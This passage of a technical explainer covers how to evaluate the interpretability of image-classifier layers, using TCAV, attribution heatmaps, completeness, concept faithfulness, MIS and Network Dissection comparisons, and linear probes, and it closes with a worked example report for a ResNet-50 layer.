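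Nicolson and colleagues also proved that two CAVs in different layers can have the same effect on every image only if the computation between the layers is linear, except for a component that repeats exactly along the first CAV. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. CAVs for "striped" in two layers therefore probably represent different aspects of stripes, and Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers.

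*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead combines the CAVs from all layers into one, then translates it back into a CAV for each layer. This greatly reduced the variation in TCAV scores across layers in three convolutional classifiers. However, the training objective penalizes such variation, so the agreement is not independent evidence that the scores are right, and it could hide real differences between layers.

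A CAV may also represent more than the concept it is labeled with. In one set of artificial images, triangles were the only red shapes, and TCAV gave "red" a high score for the class "striped triangles". Nicolson and colleagues think the network probably didn't use red, because it classified every striped triangle correctly. But the network could have treated red as extra evidence for a triangle without making any mistakes on those images, and TCAV can't distinguish between these explanations.

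### Comparing heatmaps at the same layer

Attribution methods produce saliency maps and similar heatmaps. Researchers often apply different methods to different layers, which makes comparisons between them unfair. Grad-CAM, for example, weights a layer's activation maps by their average gradients, usually in the last convolutional layer. It therefore explains only the short computation from that layer to the class score, while methods applied to the input pixels must explain the whole network.

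Rao and colleagues applied each method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. They arranged four confidently classified photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid, and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the right photograph:

$$L = \frac{\text{positive attribution inside the correct photograph}}{\text{positive attribution in the whole grid}}$$

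A perfect heatmap scores 1, and a uniform one scores 0.25.

A low score doesn't always mean the attribution method is wrong, because the network may really use the other photographs. If two photographs show dogs, the features of one can raise the score for the other's breed. A second test, DiFull, avoids this problem by giving each photograph its own classifier with no connection to the other three, so any attribution to those three is definitely wrong. It also places the same class in two opposite corners to catch methods that highlight everything resembling that class.

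These were the results for VGG19 and ResNet-152:

| Method | Input | Middle layer | Last convolutional layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Near chance | Better | Very good | Near perfect at every layer |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Poor | Very good | Highlights both copies of the class |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Good | Good | Good | Near perfect at every layer |
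| Occlusion (covering patches) | Lowest | Better | Best | Good, slightly worse in later layers |
| RISE (random masks) | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Grad-CAM looks far better than Integrated Gradients when each is used at its usual layer, but the two are about equally good at the last convolutional layer. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage comes from having less of the network to explain. Averaging the gradients over all positions causes a more serious failure on DiFull, where Grad-CAM highlights a photograph that couldn't have affected the score.

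LRP, which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, gives good results but needs careful use, because those results depend heavily on its settings and it can produce different heatmaps for two networks that compute the same function. The localizability task relies on RISE, so RISE's poor results are a reason for caution there too, although that task explains features rather than class scores.

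A method must pass DiFull, but passing is not enough, because the test can't show whether the method highlights the right part of the correct photograph. Heatmaps from the last layer are clearer than those from earlier layers, but they are coarse and explain only the end of the computation.

### How much a few neurons leave out

Even a correct explanation can omit most of what a layer does. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, argued that studying single neurons isn't enough to understand a layer, and looked for better directions. In 2025, they added a measure of completeness, the share of the layer's variance that the $k$ chosen directions explain:

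$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{Var}(a_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{Var}(a_j)}$$

The sum in the denominator covers all $n$ directions in the basis. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, Dey and colleagues needed 2,782 neurons but only 42 principal components to reach 80%. In a study, 22 participants were also better at telling an ordered series of images from a shuffled one when the series followed a component than when it followed a neuron.

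Principal components capture the most variance by definition, so their advantage over neurons on this measure is unsurprising. High variance also doesn't imply an effect on the output. Stronger evidence for the components is that removing the top ones reduced accuracy more than removing the top neurons in most layers. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) chooses directions for their relevance to the prediction instead of their variance.

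The most complete basis is not always the easiest to read. The 2020 study compared four methods on a set of artificial edge filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, recovered all three properties. Principal component analysis missed angle. Non-negative matrix factorization recovered none of the three, although people found its directions easier to recognise in Colin and colleagues' experiments. The best basis evidently depends on the layer and the test.

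Completeness over a dataset also differs from completeness for one prediction. A few neurons could explain little of a layer's total variance but account for most of the "bus" score on one photo.

### Do the concepts reproduce the prediction?

A stricter test is to rebuild the network's output from the explanation. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) does this for methods that find concepts automatically and assign each one an importance for each class. If $p_{i,k}$ is how strongly concept $k$ for class $i$ is present and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance, a simple linear reconstruction of the class score is

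$$\hat s_i = \sum_{k} \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}$$

The test compares these scores with the network's own scores for all classes, because an explanation could reproduce the "bus" score of 12.0 perfectly but give "truck" 14.0, and so predict the wrong class. Many methods with visually convincing concepts were unfaithful. The study covers only the final layer, where a linear reconstruction is most likely to work.

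Bhusal, Rampazzi and Clifford (2025), in *FACE*, build this requirement into the search for concepts. They factorize a layer's activations as before, but add a penalty on the difference between the network's original predictions and those based on the concepts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_c P_c \log \frac{P_c}{\hat P_c}$$

$P_c$ and $\hat P_c$ are the two probabilities for class $c$, and the penalty is zero only if they match for every class. FACE scored better than earlier methods on faithfulness and sparsity across three image datasets. Matching predictions doesn't guarantee that people will understand the concepts, so the concepts still need the tests used for single units.

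Another option is to design the network so that its explanations are faithful. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that shares concepts across classes, and each concept's contribution to a class score can be traced from any layer. Users found its concepts more interpretable than those of earlier methods, and its accuracy on ImageNet remained competitive. But this approach can't explain a classifier that is already trained.

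*Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) reports that user-chosen concepts were often harder for a network to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain, which casts doubt on the explanations. It also reports that people could make practical use of at most 32 concepts.

### What to report with an explanation

An evaluator should always name the layer and state where in it they read the activations. If the explanation uses TCAV or a heatmap, they should repeat it in at least one other layer and report any disagreement.

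Evaluators should also report how much of the class score the explanation accounts for. In the bus example, the three labelled channels contributed 3.8 points to the lead over "truck", and everything else contributed −0.8. These two numbers are clearer than a percentage, which would be 127%. In earlier layers, where contributions don't simply add up, the evaluator can remove all the labelled channels together and report how far the lead shrinks.

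Finally, the explanation needs a control. For named channels, this could be many random sets of three channels from the same layer with similar average activations. If one set in five contributes 3.8 points or more, the labelled channels' contribution isn't unusual. For TCAV, the evaluator should report the scores of random concepts and the linear classifier's accuracy on new images. In Nicolson and colleagues' tests on skin lesions, the classifier's accuracy for medical concepts was only 50–65% when the comparison images were random, which is too low for the resulting CAVs to mean much.

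## Judging a whole layer and comparing architectures

An explanation of one photograph may involve only a few of a layer's channels. To judge the whole layer, an evaluator has to summarize the scores of all its units, or of a random sample of them. Which of two layers looks more interpretable can depend on the summary used.

### Four ways to summarise a layer

The usual summaries of a layer are the number of unique detectors, that number as a share of all units, the mean score, and the share of units near chance. A unit is near chance if people choose correctly no more than 60% of the time in a forced-choice test. The table gives invented results for three layers.

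| | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Unique detectors | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| Unique detectors as a share of channels | 25% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Mean forced-choice score | 80% | 84% | 78% |
| Channels near chance | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Layer C has the most unique detectors and layer B has the highest mean, but layer A ranks first on the other two measures. Layer B's mean is misleading because people score 92% on 160 of its channels and 50% on the other 40, so the top images did not help them understand a fifth of the layer.

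Someone searching for a channel that detects a particular concept is most likely to find one in layer C. Layer A is safer for explaining predictions because the evaluator can't control which channels a prediction depends on.

When Zimmermann and colleagues calculated MIS for 835 networks in 2024, the best units scored about 0.95 in nearly all of them, and the averages differed mainly because of the worst units. In the networks whose unit scores varied most, the scores formed two clusters, one similar to the scores of other networks and one only slightly above 0.5. A low percentile, such as the 5th, therefore separates networks more clearly than the mean does.

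Estimating the share of units near chance takes many answers per unit. Suppose people's true success rate is 80% for every unit in a layer. With five answers per unit, about 26% of the units would score 60% or lower through bad luck, compared with about 1% with 30 answers. Testing many units once or twice each therefore gives a good estimate of a layer's mean but a poor estimate of how much its units vary.

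### AlexNet from conv1 to conv5

The human judgements of an AlexNet trained on places cover every unit in all five convolutional layers, so they contain no sampling error from the choice of units. Zhou and colleagues also sorted the interpretable units by the kind of thing they respond to:

| Layer | Interpretable units | Share | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
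| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Conv4 has the most interpretable units, but conv5 has the highest proportion of interpretable units. Conv2 has more than twice as many interpretable units as conv1, but a smaller proportion of its units are interpretable.

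Between conv1 and conv5, colour units gradually fall from 63% to 6% of the interpretable units, and object units rise from 4% to 59%. Texture units are the most common type in conv2. Object units outnumber them by conv3, although the number of texture units keeps rising until conv4. No unit in the first two layers detects a part.

If a unit counts as interpretable only when people also accept its Network Dissection label, the shares from conv1 to conv5 are roughly 22%, 28%, 35%, 40% and 54%. The dip at conv2 disappears, and conv5's share is well over twice conv1's. Much of this apparent benefit of depth arises because the automatic labels describe early units poorly.

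Even the figures from human evaluation are based on top-activating patches, so the 76% for conv5 doesn't mean people could predict how those units respond to ordinary images.

### Two rankings of architectures

Network Dissection and MIS produced the two largest comparisons of architectures, and their results seem to contradict each other:

| | Network Dissection | MIS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Five architectures, with various training tasks | 835 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet |
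| Layers | Last convolutional layer | All except the first and last |
| Summary | Number of unique detectors | Mean over all units |
| Ranked first | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
| Rank of GoogLeNet | Fourth of five | First of 835 |
| Relation to accuracy | Networks with more object detectors transfer better | More accurate networks score lower |

In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues had found the same order in 2017, without DenseNet. Dividing the count by the number of units puts VGG-16 first. Its last convolutional layer has 512 channels, compared with 2,048 for ResNet-152, so a quarter as many detectors give it the same share.

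Average MIS was negatively correlated with ImageNet accuracy, at about −0.5. GoogLeNet also ranked first among the nine networks from the 2023 human study when the researchers used less extreme query images, from the 2nd and 98th percentiles. The middle of the ranking was less stable, and ResNet-50 dropped from third to sixth.

Both results can be right because Network Dissection scores a layer by how many concepts from the method's vocabulary it covers, whereas MIS scores a unit by how alike its top images look. Forty channels that all detect blue can each have an excellent MIS, but together they add only one unique detector. A channel that detects the corners of rooms can also have a high MIS, but it adds no unique detector because Broden has no such label. A wide layer, like layer C above, can have many unique detectors alongside hundreds of unpredictable channels.

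The methods also measure different parts of the network. The last convolutional layer, where Network Dissection finds the most object detectors, is one of about 150 convolutional layers in ResNet-152. A network could have unusually many object detectors in that layer and still have mediocre average interpretability across the whole network.

The comparisons also measure accuracy differently. Zhou and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each network's last-layer activations and tested them on three new datasets, two of scenes and one of objects. Networks with more unique object detectors tended to do better. But the supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters, with the supervised ones ahead on both measures, so the correlation may mostly reflect the gap between the groups rather than a trend within either. Among the best networks, the ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet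 did better on object images than the one trained on places, despite having fewer object detectors.

The MIS study has no comparable group of weak networks, since all 835 can classify ImageNet photographs. Average MIS tends to fall as accuracy rises, but accuracy accounts for less than a third of the variation in average MIS, so individual networks can depart from the trend. For example, a ResNet-50 with group normalization (an alternative to batch normalization) was 12 points more accurate than GoogLeNet (81.2% versus 69.2%), but its MIS was only 0.007 lower (0.901 versus 0.908).

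In tests with people, more accurate networks were neither clearly more nor clearly less interpretable. Accuracy didn't predict people's scores with photographs in the 2023 study of nine networks. Colin and colleagues found no correlation between interpretability and task performance on any benchmark they examined, though they tested only six transformers. The concentration of a feature's activity in small regions did predict interpretability, as did how closely a network's grouping of broad categories matched people's. Similarity to people's finer perceptual judgements did not. An evaluator who wants an interpretable network therefore has to test the candidates directly and can't choose one by its accuracy.

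### Depth, width and layer type

Within a network, average MIS starts high, falls over the first fifth of the layers, rises steadily, then drops again in the last tenth. The earliest layers probably score high because they respond to simple features such as colours, which make top images easy to match.

This curve is an average over hundreds of networks and only weakly predicts the MIS of a single layer. Zimmermann and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between depth and MIS for convolutional and linear layers together, but they calculated it after averaging the layers into 30 groups, which removes most of the scatter. Across individual layers the correlation is 0.38, so depth accounts for only about 14% of the variation. For batch-normalization layers, the correlation drops similarly, from 0.77 to 0.33, and group-normalization layers show no clear trend.

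In the earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues, people's scores had little relationship with layer depth in most of the nine networks. The exceptions were the two trained with CLIP, in which later layers scored clearly higher. The researchers suggest that training on very large datasets may raise the scores of later layers and lower those of early ones. However, each layer's average is based on very few units.

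In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues reported that earlier layers scored higher than the final one in DINOv2, a transformer. These are their results for sparse autoencoder features on photographs of birds:

| Layer | Monosemanticity Score | Autointerpretability Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.061 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.045 | 0.30 |
| Final | 0.050 | 0.35 |

The two scores peak at different layers, both before the final one. Only layer 5 beats the final layer on both measures, and layer 8 is worse than the final layer on both. These results are a good reason not to assume that the last layer is best, but they don't show a steady decline with depth. The study also didn't test convolutional classifiers.

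Wider layers tend to have a higher MIS, which would be expected if extra channels reduce the need for superposition. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation is 0.94 when layers are averaged into five groups but only 0.26 across individual layers. For batch normalization it is 0.06. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that other factors, such as depth, could explain the relationship. Convolutional networks usually have more channels in later layers, so the effects of width and depth are hard to separate.

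Zhou and colleagues tested width more directly by widening AlexNet and retraining it. Tripling the width of conv5 produced more unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels brought no significant increase. They suggest that AlexNet may have reached a limit on how many concepts it can separate, or on how many are useful for recognising places. Broden's vocabulary could also limit the number of unique detectors found.

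Linear layers had the highest average MIS, followed by convolution, batch normalization and layer normalization layers. The differences are small, but statistically significant because the study includes so many scores. Not every network has every layer type, so comparing layer types is partly a comparison between architectures. Input resolution had no apparent effect.

### Training data, methods and time

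Networks trained on places had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues explain that scenes consist of many objects, so training a network to recognise scenes encourages object detectors to form. Broden may inflate the difference, because many of its object labels and all of its scene labels come from a dataset of scenes.

Self-supervised versions of AlexNet had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One that was trained to colour greyscale photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour. A ResNet-18 trained on image captions developed many object detectors.

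To study training methods, Zhou and colleagues retrained an AlexNet with one change at a time:

| Version | Accuracy | Effect on detectors in conv5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three new random starting points | About 50.0% | Similar numbers |
| No dropout | 49.2% | More textures, fewer objects |
| Batch normalization added | 50.5% | Significantly fewer detectors |

They suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for the network to rotate its activations during training, which would spread concepts across channels. The experiment is better evidence about batch normalization than the comparison of layer types, because the rest of the architecture stayed the same. But the effect may not carry over to other architectures, because ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 both use batch normalization and had the most detectors.

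Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs. Its average MIS rose to about 0.93 after the first epoch, mainly because of the later layers, then declined for the rest of training as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise.

In AlexNet, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the training set. MIS peaked at about the same stage in the ResNet-50. This fits the idea that complex features replace simple ones, but the networks and datasets were different, and nobody measured both scores on the same network.

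An evaluation of a layer also applies only to the version of the network that was tested. When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on images of places, only 139 of its 256 conv5 units (54%) kept their labels. One unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. For 96 of the 117 units that changed, the new concept bore some resemblance to the old one in shape, texture or colour.

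### What a linear probe measures

An evaluator can also ask how much a simple classifier could learn from a layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, call such classifiers probes. For a layer with activations $h$, the probe is

$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The researcher trains $W$ and $b$ to predict the image's class, keeps the network's own weights fixed, and measures the error on new images. These are some of the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

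| Output of block | Channels | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 94% |
| 3 | 256 | 88% |
| 7 | 512 | 76% |
| 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

The falling error doesn't mean that later layers contain more information about the image. If $X$ is the image, and $Y$ and $Z$ are the outputs of an earlier and a later layer, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Later layers can only preserve or lose information, but they can rearrange it so that a weighted sum is enough to separate the classes. A probe measures this ease of reading.

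Comparisons between layers need to account for the number of inputs to each probe. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel's map to one number to keep the probes small, which left the probe on the last block with eight times as many inputs as the one on the first. Some of the improvement may come from these extra inputs. An untrained network is also a useful baseline, because layers can reduce probe error without any training. In a small network for handwritten digits, random layers alone reduced it from 8% to 2%.

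A probe can decode information from a layer even if interpretable units don't represent it. The random rotation that removed most of the unique detectors from AlexNet's conv5 would not change a probe's accuracy, because the probe's weights can reverse the rotation.

A probe can also combine weak evidence from hundreds of channels, none of which people could predict. The linear classifiers in TCAV can do the same, so high accuracy for "striped" doesn't mean that the layer has a stripe channel.

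### A report on one ResNet-50 layer

A useful report pairs each result with the claim it supports. The example below is for layer2_2_conv2, a 3 × 3 convolution with 128 channels in the second stage of ResNet-50. Zimmermann and colleagues measured its average MIS as 0.854. Alain and Bengio measured the probe error of 79% at the output of the same block in another trained copy of the network. All other figures are invented.

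| Item | Example entry | Claim it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Channels, read before batch normalization and averaged over positions | The results apply to channels read this way |
| Live units | 126 of 128; two are constant on ImageNet | Shares can refer to all channels or only to live ones |
| Sample | 40 random live channels for human tests, all 126 for automatic tests | The human average is an estimate for the live channels |
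| Concept labels | 20 unique detectors, or 16% of channels; 6 in an untrained copy | Strong activations in some channels coincide with labelled concepts |
| Fit of labels | Median correlation of 0.15 on new images | The labels explain little of the channels' overall behaviour |
| Forced choice | 78% ± 5 points; 58% with uninformative references | Top images help people predict responses to other extreme images |
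| Less extreme queries | 63% | People can predict moderate activations only slightly |
| Spread | Standard deviation of 13 points; 5 of 40 channels score 60% or less | Channels differ widely, and some are close to chance |
| MIS | 0.854; 0.76 in an untrained copy | The layer can be compared with others scored on the same images |
| Ablation | 12 of 40 channels hurt the predicted classes more than any of 20 controls; about 2 would by chance | Some of the tested channels contribute to classification |
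| Linear probe | 79% error; 97% in an untrained copy | Some class information is linearly decodable from the block |

The spread needs a correction for the limited number of answers. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ channels' scores, $p_i$ is the score of channel $i$, and each channel has $r$ answers, the variance between channels is approximately

$$\sigma_b^2 \approx s^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{r-1}$$

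With 30 answers per channel, an observed standard deviation of 15 points falls to about 13 after removing sampling noise. To compare two layers, the evaluator should report the margin of error for the difference between their averages. If each average has a margin of 5 points, the margin for the difference is about 7, so scores of 78% and 74% are too close to show which layer is more interpretable.

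The report should include a second basis if possible. Zimmermann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on this layer with ten times as many features as channels, and average MIS rose to as much as 0.922. They saw no strong benefit in a GoogLeNet layer whose channels already averaged 0.912.

In the example, the forced-choice result means that people correctly identify the more activating of two extreme images 78% of the time. This doesn't justify saying that 78% of the layer's channels are interpretable, which is a claim about how many channels pass a stated test.
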